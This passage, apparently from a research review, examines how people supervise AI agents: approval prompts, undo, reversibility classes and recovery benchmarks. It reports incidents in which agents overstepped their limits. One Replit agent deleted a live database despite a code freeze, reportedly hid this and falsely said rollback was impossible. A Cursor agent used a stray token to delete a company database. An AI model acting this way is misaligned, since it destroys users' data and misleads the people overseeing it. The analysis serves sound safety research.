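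Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. Each saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 6%. A bigger limitation is that the software had to detect the error before it could turn the line blue. A real system that could do that could withhold the answer instead. Still, the result shows that people with coarse trust can avoid almost all errors if something quick and reliable points the errors out, as a failed test does for a programmer.

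*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer, which an account of the AI's reasoning seldom does. For example, software can highlight the parts of a defendant's record that most influenced a prediction of reoffending, but nobody can use the highlights to check whether the prediction is right. By contrast, a proposed path through a maze is quick to check, even though finding one is slow.

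Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results. In five, the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw the AI's answers and confidence without an explanation.

This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations allow verification. They count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic questions, which is debatable. One of the five favourable results comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

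Fok and Weld's favourable examples include answering a factual question with a passage from a trusted source. Glassman's search for the chance of having twins shows how this can fail, because the quoted figures were accurate but answered a different question. A reader can quickly check that a quotation is accurate, but may have to read the whole page to check that it answers the question. Summaries have the same problem, because a reader has to read the original to be sure that nothing important is missing.

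### Explanations, probabilities and planted errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on the same tasks. In one experiment, 100 students worked on ten difficult visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. Four groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either alone or with extra information, and a fifth group worked without AI. The AI was wrong on four of the puzzles. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they also saw a written explanation, and 37.5% when they instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

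These figures are weaker evidence for showing probabilities than they appear, because each comes from only 80 wrong answers and the differences between the four groups with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The groups also worked with different AI models, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities.

Both figures probably understate how often people noticed an error. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's answer and then found the right one. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who doubted the AI's answer would have had no better one. The ability to undo it would not have helped them much on its own.

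Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer first and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

Explanations did much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, which were again wrong four times in ten.

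| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This counts somewhat against Fok and Weld's view that written reasons do not help people verify answers to logic questions. A reader can check each step of an argument against the text of the question, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture. Probabilities helped little, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The gain in overall accuracy is clear, but the paper prints the same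 test result for accuracy and for corrections, so one of them may be a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

People did not make full use of the probabilities on the visual puzzles either. Cohen and colleagues calculated that software would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves, if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They derived this rule afterwards from the same responses, so it might do less well on new ones. But the result suggests that knowing when to trust the AI is still useful where people can't easily check an answer.

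Experts also miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. This is encouraging for recoverable errors, because if larger errors do more harm, catching 44% of errors prevents more than 44% of the harm. However, the experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they recognised a problem with its output.

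Some designs make people think harder before they accept an answer, for instance by making them wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But when the AI was wrong, people without AI still did better than people with either kind of help. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that these designs also made people reject more correct advice, and that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to avoid the designs that work best.

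An AI can also set out evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a test in which people had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people given a conventional explanation. Evaluative AI probably helps because people can't just accept a ready-made answer. For the same reason, it saves them less work.

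### Supervising agents

With an agent, the user has to judge a plan or a series of actions instead of a single answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

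He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan the researchers had given full marks, or distrusted any other plan. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group. On the three with good plans, 75% to 97% had calibrated trust. Being able to edit plans or approve steps did not improve calibration.

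This measure can mislead because a flawed plan sometimes works and a good one sometimes fails when the agent carries it out. Comparing trust with the actual outcome is more informative. The table makes this comparison for the people who could only watch, using trust figures calculated from He and colleagues' calibration rates.

| Task | People who trusted the plan | Runs in which the agent succeeded |
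|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

The agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, but trust hardly varied. Trust this coarse would do little harm if people fixed mistakes as they came up. Participants who controlled each step could correct an action before it ran, or repeat it if they disliked the result. Of the 124 people with this control, 114 changed at least one action. But on the trip to Japan, where the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request, they raised the success rate only from 6% to about 23%.

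People who could edit plans also made the good ones worse on average. Among those who could edit the plan but not control the steps, success at changing the alarm fell from 95% to 75%. Over all six tasks, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could only watch, and found the work more demanding. An interface that makes the AI's choices easy to change therefore helps only if people can tell which choices need changing.

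People did become more sceptical after seeing the result. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them, so the result was wrong every time. Among people who could only watch, 11% distrusted the plan beforehand and 48% distrusted the result afterwards, while the rest trusted it. If they had been able to undo the exchange at that point, about half might have done so.

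Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment on approval prompts. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the tester got a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

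Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify replacing most approval prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Programmers protecting their own work might well be more careful, although users of the real product also approve nearly every prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the study, so readers can't tell from the 89% figure how well the check separates dangerous commands from safe ones.

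Accurate coarse trust can make people worse at noticing errors. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. That expectation may be almost perfectly calibrated, but it also makes reading the next prompt seem like a waste of time.

A person can also judge every approval prompt correctly and still let harm through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines agents whose actions are each allowed but together break a rule. It proposes an approval screen that links each new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences, because someone who sees only the latest command lacks the context to judge it.

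### Rare errors

Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session, while the AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes and two-fifths of Cohen and colleagues' questions. If people look less carefully when errors are rare, experiments with frequent errors overstate how well they catch mistakes in everyday work. Anthropic's figures fit this idea but do not prove it, because the testers may have stopped fewer commands late in the session because they were tired or bored. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would have to give some people many dangerous commands and others very few, in sessions of the same length.

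Even if rare errors are easier to miss, a more reliable system can be safer. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches half of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 errors get past her. If an update cuts the error rate to 2% and she then catches only 14% of errors, about 17 get past her. She is much better off overall, but each error is more likely to go unnoticed. If errors on one kind of task are especially harmful and remain as common as before, she could be worse off, because she has stopped looking for them.

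### Whether undo makes people less careful

People check more when they have more to lose from a mistake. In another of Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Undo reduces the harm from a mistake, so by the same logic it should make people check less. But higher stakes do not always make people more cautious. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, payments raised the share of right answers but did not significantly increase the share of "I don't know" answers.

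Few experiments seem to compare people who can undo AI output with people who can't. The closest evidence comes from a virtual reality study that didn't involve AI. In *UndoPort* (Müller, Ye and colleagues, 2023), 24 people collected coins from the corridors of a virtual maze, sometimes with a button that returned them to their previous position. They revisited corridors slightly more often with the button (0.5 times per coin) than without it (0.4).

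The extra errors may have occurred because people who can easily go back take less care to remember where they have been, but the details point at least as much to disorientation. The extra errors appeared only when the view cut to black during each jump, not when people saw themselves move. If people with the undo button were being careless, we would also expect them to spend less time looking around before they entered the first corridor, but they did not clearly do so.

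*Just Undo It* (2024) found that people working in virtual reality felt more successful when they had undo, but did not necessarily achieve more. Some said they were not afraid to make mistakes and were willing to take risks. That can be an advantage, because a writer who knows she can restore her draft may try a bold AI edit she would otherwise have refused, and find she likes it. The danger is that she also feels protected from mistakes she has not noticed.

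Undo can make up for less careful checking only if people catch enough of the errors later. Suppose a user without undo checks carefully and rejects 60% of the AI's wrong outputs, so 40% get through. With undo, she relaxes and rejects only 30%, so 70% get through. She must then notice and reverse at least 43% of those to leave no more errors in her work than before. She saves some time on checking, but if nothing later draws her attention to the mistakes, her work will contain more errors than it would without undo.

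## Tests and incidents that show what can be undone

A user who has noticed an AI system's mistake still has to reverse it, which usually takes one click in a document. But agents also delete databases, change bookings and send messages, and whether anyone can reverse those actions depends on what was saved beforehand and who has seen the result. Tests from 2026 show that undo commands can fail or destroy other people's work, and that agents rarely repair their own errors. In two well-known cases where an agent deleted a company's database, the owners got the data back, but at first they had good reason to think it was gone.

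### Checking results instead of proposals

Usually a person reads and approves an agent's code or command before it runs, but code is notoriously hard to understand. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that in many cases the agent should act first and a person should then check the outcome, because people can often judge what an agent has done more easily than what it proposes to do. For example, someone who can't tell from a script which photos it will move can easily see which photos have moved.

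The currency exchange experiment by He and colleagues gives this some support. Many more people distrusted the wrong result than had distrusted the flawed plan, though about half still missed the error.

Acting first is dangerous unless something limits the harm, so Patil and colleagues combine it with undo and "damage confinement". Undo is simplest for files and databases, where the software has full access and can keep earlier versions. An email service like Gmail gives it less control, so it might have to copy each message before deleting it. Saving everything after every action would use a lot of resources, so they suggest saving checkpoints around groups of actions. For actions that nobody can undo, damage confinement restricts what the agent may do. A user might let it read her email but not send any, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny it access to her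 bank account.

One of their examples of undo is deleting a Slack message that the agent should not have sent, which works only if nobody has read it. They also warn that feedback on an agent's work can arrive late, after other work has built on the mistake. Some harm leaves no trace in the result. If an agent emails a private file to a stranger, the file on the user's computer looks the same.

### What exact restoration requires

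*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every change may meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

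They use these requirements to sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three requirements met | Act, then tell the user |
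| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone |

The classes do not measure harm, so Waghmare and Sufi want developers to assess severity separately. A fully restorable action can still do serious damage before anyone undoes it. They assign to R4 any action that their software does not recognise.

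Their draft registry covers 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. It puts 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4, with the rest in between. Among the tools that change anything, 57% are in R4. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, which helps explain why they differ so much from Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible.

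Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of the registry. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%). Waghmare and Sufi warn that this does not measure accuracy. Sufi is a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved ratings proposed by an AI, some of which rested on mistakes. The sample also included far more tools from the rarer classes than a random sample would.

Sufi's rating was higher than the registry's for 67 tools and lower for only six. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but he rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change or who could reverse it. If two careful assessments of the same tool can differ on this, ordinary users will often not know which of an agent's actions they can undo.

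Developers already label many tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive." Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools. For 118 of them, the resulting class differed from the one in the registry. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without approval when the registry required it. For another 41, the hints required approval and the registry did not. The registry is itself a draft, so nobody knows which is right in each case.

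Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 from a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. The reversibility rules did better on attacks, stopping the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify it, while the simpler rule stopped it in 18. That advantage depended entirely on treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

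### Undo that erases newer work

Restoring an old version can also remove good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent edited each file, and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all four files. A more cautious rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This protected the later work but left the agent's edit in place.

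A three-way merge compared the saved copy with the agent's version and the current file, then removed the agent's changes and kept the rest. When the agent and someone else had changed the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a human.

Git, the system most programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code, undid the wrong change when a colleague had added a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent's. Its documented way to undo a commit is to step back by one, which removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's there. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work was not lost.

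In a database test, researchers undid an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table, which also erased a row someone had added in the meantime. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so an automatic check comparing the two states would have found nothing wrong.

The same action can be reversible in one program and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, then reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the text was in an editor with formatting, the editor came back empty in all three browsers. They chose these tests to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often undo fails in everyday use.

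Even occasional failures matter when the stakes are high. The earlier formula for the effective cost of an error assumed that reversing a noticed error always works. If it works only with probability s, the formula becomes

effective cost = qsr + (1 − qs)β,

where q is the share of errors the user notices, r the cost of reversing one and β the harm from an error that stays. Take the earlier example of a user who notices 99% of errors that cost 99 each and can undo them for free. If undo always works, she should accept the AI's output when it is at least 75% reliable. If undo fails one time in ten, the effective cost rises from about 1 to 10.8 and the threshold to about 96%. That is roughly the same as if undo always worked but she missed one error in ten.

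### Agents repairing their own errors

Users would not need to know how to undo anything if agents could repair their own mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether they can, using 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks. Many such errors give no warning. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the command succeeded. The researchers restored the simulation to its state just after each error and had different models continue from there, in 5,760 runs.

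The 12 models worked either without help or with one of three kinds of help: a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In most tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all the models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Telling the models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference for most of them. So a user who notices a mistake and tells the agent about it may not get it fixed. She may have to explain how to repair it, and many users don't know the system well enough to do that.

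Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the errors could not be fixed, and they could not establish whether another 57 could be. In the two simulations that included GPT-6.1-sol, the best model completed 54% of recoveries from fixable errors when given a plan. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and GPT-6.1-sol did much better than most of those ten at repairing errors without a plan. Newer models may do better still.

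The tests also show that a user can learn little from an agent's apparent success. In one simulation of everyday apps, 84 runs passed the test for completing the task, but 40 of those left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. In the phone and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

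Dokme and colleagues also studied when errors become impossible to fix. They followed 30 runs step by step and found 14 errors that an agent could still have corrected at the end. For nine others, they could identify the moment when correction became impossible, and it was always the mistaken action itself. Only a check before the action could have helped in those nine cases.

Agents that control a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard have similar trouble. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed such agents off course and tested whether they returned the computer to its earlier state. Two screens can look identical while a hidden settings file differs, so the researchers also replayed the remaining steps of a successful run to see whether they still worked. The agents seldom restored the earlier state unprompted, and the strongest open-weight model did so less than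 1% of the time on average. Telling agents to restore a particular earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, so they had some ability that they were not using.

An agent can fix some mistakes without going back. If it types the wrong number into a spreadsheet, for example, it can type the right one. The low rates therefore do not mean the agents left every error uncorrected. But attempts to go back can also do damage, because an agent may carry on as if it had restored the earlier state when it had not.

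In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a 2025 case in which the same confusion caused an agent's mistake and ruined its attempt at repair. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved the files anyway, which destroyed them one by one. The user noticed at once and asked for them back, but the agent searched for them in the folder that had never existed. The error was easy to notice and judge, but the files could not be recovered without a copy stored outside the agent's reach.

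### Replit and a rollback that was said to be impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

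The deletion took some work to notice because, according to SaaStr, the agent tried to conceal it. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands. The error was easy to judge, since anyone can see without expertise that an empty database is wrong.

In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Recovery nearly failed as a result, but he then found that the rollback worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ slightly on how he did it, but in both the data came back and the agent was wrong. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was probably guessing.

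The deletion was therefore a recoverable error that looked unrecoverable. To find that out, Lemkin needed to know that the agent was unreliable on one subject, how its own platform worked. He told Fortune that he would have challenged its claim if he had known then what he knew now. This is a problem for the idea that being able to undo errors makes precise trust unnecessary, because a user who asks an agent whether something can be undone has to decide whether to trust the answer.

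According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback removes everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database. It can therefore erase good work along with the mistake, as restoring a whole file can.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the documentation. Replit's automatic checkpoints include connected databases, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Separating the databases probably protects users most, because it works even if they don't notice an error.

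### PocketOS and two routes to the same deletion

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave control of the whole Railway account, and the agent used it to send a delete command.

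PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. The deletion was clearly a mistake, but Crane could not reverse it himself. Someone who deleted the same data on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used Railway's interface for programs, where deletion took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and the most recent one Crane could find was three months old.

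Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The deletion still did not meet Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for a restorable action, because Crane depended on Railway's staff to restore the data.

A user who had learned from the website that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about the agent's deletion. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. This makes coarse trust safer, because customers only have to notice a deletion within two days instead of predicting whether an agent might delete a database.

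In a less fortunate case, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a TV show in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air.

Customers would struggle to find out in advance how well they could recover from such a mistake. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents used tools and 37 clearly showed what records were kept of their actions, but only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo had deliberately looked for detailed documents, so typical ones may be even less informative. Developers may also have unpublished safeguards.

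### Invented citations in court filings

Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and people cite them in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which this or a similar AI error came up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave his count as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

These errors are very easy to correct before filing, because a lawyer can look up a case and delete the citation if the case does not exist. The people in the database apparently did not check, or checked badly, so being able to edit their drafts did not help them.

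Once a brief is filed, the other side or the court usually has to deal with the error. The filer may still recover. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers won despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. But the time others spent is lost. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in a January ruling that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's money, and can harm the reputation of judges named as authors of fake opinions.

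The filer often suffers much less, and so has less reason to check. In Canada, 77% of 250 filings examined by the legal information company Lexum ended with a warning or no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

Some errors are harder to judge than an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone who looks up a misdescribed case will find that it exists, and may check no further. To catch the error, they have to read and understand the opinion.

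That is harder for people without a lawyer, who accounted for 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis and 83% of the Canadian decisions Lexum examined. They may be unable to recover from an error that a lawyer could catch in a few minutes.

### Why incidents give no error rate

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. He may well be right, but the count would also fall if more people checked their citations or if the remaining errors became harder to spot. In Canada, the count is still rising, from 104 decisions in all of 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

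A case enters the database only if someone notices the error and a court mentions it, so, as Charlotin explains, the database does not track all fake citations. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI either. The 2,334 bad filings would be about 0.2% of a million filings but 2.3% of 100,000. The counts are therefore compatible with different views of how common fake citations are. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, while Tom Macintosh Zheng, a co-founder of the service that compiles the Canadian figures, called them "probably the tip of the iceberg".

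News about agents is even more selective. If an agent deletes a database and the owner restores it in a minute, no journalist writes about it, so recovery looks harder than it is. Mistakes also look easier to notice than they are, because there is no story when an agent changes a few prices and nobody notices. Deletions are unusually visible mistakes, so we can learn almost nothing from the Replit and PocketOS cases about how often users miss an agent's errors. The cases do show that a way to recover can exist without the user knowing about it, which takes only one case to show.

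### What developers ask of models before irreversible actions

Developers also try to prevent such errors by writing rules for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works on its own. Anthropic thinks stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Since waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, it also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

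The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also ask models to control the side effects of their actions and tell users about them. The spec says a model that might have misunderstood a request should lean towards caution to avoid irreversible harm.

Both sets of rules resemble Horvitz's thresholds, under which a system should act if a mistake would be easy to undo and ask otherwise. To follow the rules, a model has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's tests suggest that recognising them often depends on facts a model may not have, such as whether a backup exists or who else has edited the file.

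A model that can state a rule may still not follow it. Computing reports that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Railway's 48-hour delay would have protected the data whether or not the agent had asked.

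## What usage records and surveys show

Usage records clearly show that people who use coding agents heavily tend to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The records contain little about how many of the agents' errors people catch. In surveys, many developers say they trust AI output when they can easily check it, but that does not show how often they check.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns programming, where errors are easier to recover from than in most work. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and delay its release until it works. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

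### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026, including some from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

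Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent partway through 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic explains that users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong.

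That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it looks, because experienced users' turns may contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt set off about five actions when it came from a novice at the task and about twelve when it came from an expert. Expertise at a task differs from experience with the tool, but if experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, then by interrupting 9% of them they interrupt less often per action than new users do.

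Users also often interrupt Claude for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to give Claude missing technical context or correct it, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other times, users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The heaviest users may have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The figures for new users include many people who never used the tool that much. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore reflect which users stayed rather than a change in anyone's habits.

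Records from outside Anthropic give better evidence that people correct agents afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. These programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Objections after the agent had stopped were therefore about ten times as common as interruptions. A language model labelled these objections, and the programmers, as early adopters working on public code, may be more careful than most.

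### How many actions are irreversible or unsupervised

Anthropic's February report also uses records from its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as editing a file. It used Claude to estimate, from each call and its context, how risky the call was and whether a person was involved. By these estimates, 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% had a human involved in some way.

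For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not read the records, but it checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. For example, a call might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may also review an agent's work later, and Anthropic can't see those reviews.

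The 0.8% figure is also uncertain because a single call may not show whether backups exist or who has seen the result, and whether anyone can undo an action often depends on these.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a much larger share of sessions could contain one. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so if irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 27% of sessions of that length would include at least one. They are probably bunched together, though, because an agent that answers customers sends one email after another, while one that tidies code may never do anything irreversible. The true share could therefore be much lower, but Anthropic cannot calculate it for the API because it has no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions.

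Sampling single calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

People supervised complex tasks less often than simple ones. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is partly unavoidable, because few people can approve hundreds of steps one by one. But mistakes in complex tasks are probably also the hardest to spot afterwards.

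### Approval prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have either worked in that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

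Anthropic thinks the approval rate suggests that many people click without reading. Its experiment is better evidence, because paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The approval rate alone cannot show this, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it questioned only 16 people. Three of them read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

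Claude Code users do not approve everything, however. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

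The same paper collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. This does not show that auto-approval makes damage more likely, because the paper covers only cases that went wrong. If most people work with auto-approval on, most damage would happen with it on even if it added no risk.

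A 39% rejection rate shows that people pay attention to plans, but it doesn't mean that they catch 39% of bad ones. A user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment made good plans worse by editing them. The division of labour was similar in Anthropic's June report, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who works this way can stop the agent from pursuing the wrong goal, but she has to notice poor execution from the result.

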